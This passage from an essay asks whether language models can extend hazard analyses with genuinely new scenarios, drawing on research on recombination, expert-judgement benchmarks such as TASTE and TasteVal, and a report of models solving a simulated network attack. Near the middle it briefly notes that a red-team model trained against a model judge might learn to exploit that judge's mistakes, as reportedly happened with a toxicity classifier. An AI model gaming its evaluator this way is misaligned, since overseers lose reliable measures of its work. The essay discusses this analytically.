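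Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models, predicting each word or symbol from the ones before it, is a poor way to learn such tasks. By the time the model has to name the parent, it has already seen both children, so it can look up which parent they share. As a result, it must learn which children belong together pair by pair, rather than learning to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children. With 10 parents who have 20 children each, that means learning nearly 4,000 pairs instead of 200 links between parent and child.

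The results fit this explanation. Training a two-billion-parameter model to predict all parts of an answer at once raised its score nearly fivefold on the tasks about new connections. Models trained in the usual way failed mainly by copying their training data. The researchers also put a string of random characters in front of each training example. When given new random strings, the model then produced varied answers, even when it always chose the most likely next symbol.

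So training can make a model recombine more and copy less. But these models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the experiments didn't cover reinforcement learning or step-by-step reasoning. The tasks also exclude extension. The researchers would have to score a child that belonged to none of the parents as an error, just as the York format checker would reject a wet patch on the floor. They acknowledge that they tested only novelty of the same kind as the training examples, not what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls transformative creativity.

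### Do models only recombine?

Sceptics argue that a language model can only rearrange its training text, and so can't predict anything really new. Models' tendency to copy and to give similar answers partly supports this view. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite studies in which research ideas from language models were rephrased versions of existing ones, although other researchers dispute such findings.

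The strength of the claim that models only recombine what they have read depends on the size of the pieces. If a piece can be as small as a word, every hazard analysis ever written is a recombination, so the claim doesn't distinguish machines from people. The claim looks false if the pieces are whole hazards. One model suggested that a drone might drain its battery by dodging birds, and it had probably never read about that hazard, although it had certainly read about birds.

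In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved a simulated attack on a company's network that took the institute five months to build. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the institute described some of their work as "original and experimental security research", which it hadn't seen models do on their own before. This is evidence that models can do more than repeat known attacks. It is weaker evidence that they can invent hazards, because they had a definite goal and could find out whether each step had worked.

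The usual reply to the sceptics is that people do much the same, and that recombination may be enough. Past accidents support the second point. The fire at Browns Ferry involved ordinary cables, and the *Columbia* hazard combined two things NASA knew about, foam and falling debris. An extension only has to be new to the system's description, so a model trained on text about mopping, beepers and birds can add them to a description that lacks them, even if all its output comes in some way from its training data.

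The first half of the reply is less convincing. People do recombine what they know, but they also go and look. The porter who mentions the mopped floor has slipped on it. If nobody has written down that the night staff tape over the robot's scanner, a model can only guess it from similar stories, while a nurse can report it. Training on more documents won't close this gap, but a model could close it by reading the robot's logs or questioning the staff.

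Recombination also produces far more combinations than anyone can review. A thousand known elements can form about 166 million groups of three, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need over 300 years without a break. Whether recombination is enough therefore depends on how well a person or machine can pick out the few combinations that matter.

### The missing checker

Mathematics shows what a machine can do when it has a reliable checker. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).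 A model that works with such a checker can make thousands of mistakes and keep only what passes.

Computers can do only part of the checking of an invented hazard. A program can compare the scenario with the existing analysis, and a simulator can show whether it leads to harm. But no tool can check whether the scenario could really happen in the way that Lean can check a proof. A model trained only to cause crashes in a simulator would soon produce impossible scenarios, such as a pedestrian running at 80 km/h.

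Partial substitutes exist, but each discourages extrapolation to new hazards. Adaptive stress testing rewards likely disturbances, but someone must first supply their probabilities, and nobody has a probability for an event that isn't in the description. A checker that requires a precedent will mark down any scenario without one. Another language model could judge plausibility, much as the automated auditors use models to judge misbehaviour, but a red team model trained against it might learn to exploit its mistakes, as happened with the toxicity classifier.

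*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how good models are at judgements that no computer can verify, using proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal in a pair 77% of the time.

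The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%), when guessing would get 46 on average. With only 92 pairs, each model's score was uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Chance could explain almost all the models' scores, including those of some models that led on other tests. Newer models did no better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), Sarah Wang reported a November rerun in which two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

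The comparison may be unfair to the models. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The labels record which proposal researchers preferred, not which would have led to better research.

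Models do much better when they can measure the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate program ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing, a 2.3-fold advantage (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Choosing experiments is a different task from comparing proposals, so the two tests don't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, the contrast suggests that models may become good at finding harmful scenarios in a simulator well before they can be trusted to judge which are realistic.

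It is also easier to judge whether a mopped floor could make a robot slide than whether a research proposal is promising, because the answer depends more on facts and less on taste. A model might therefore do better on hazards than it did in *TASTE*. Testing this would require a set of scenarios that experts had marked as possible or impossible.

The method behind *TASTE* would help to produce such a set. Discussion and the confidence filter together raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%, and the larger gap in scores then raised it further. But filtering removes cases that experts disagree about, and in hazard analysis those may be the most important. For example, a model trained on the confident judgements of aviation security experts in 1999 might well have learned to reject a suicide hijacking scenario.
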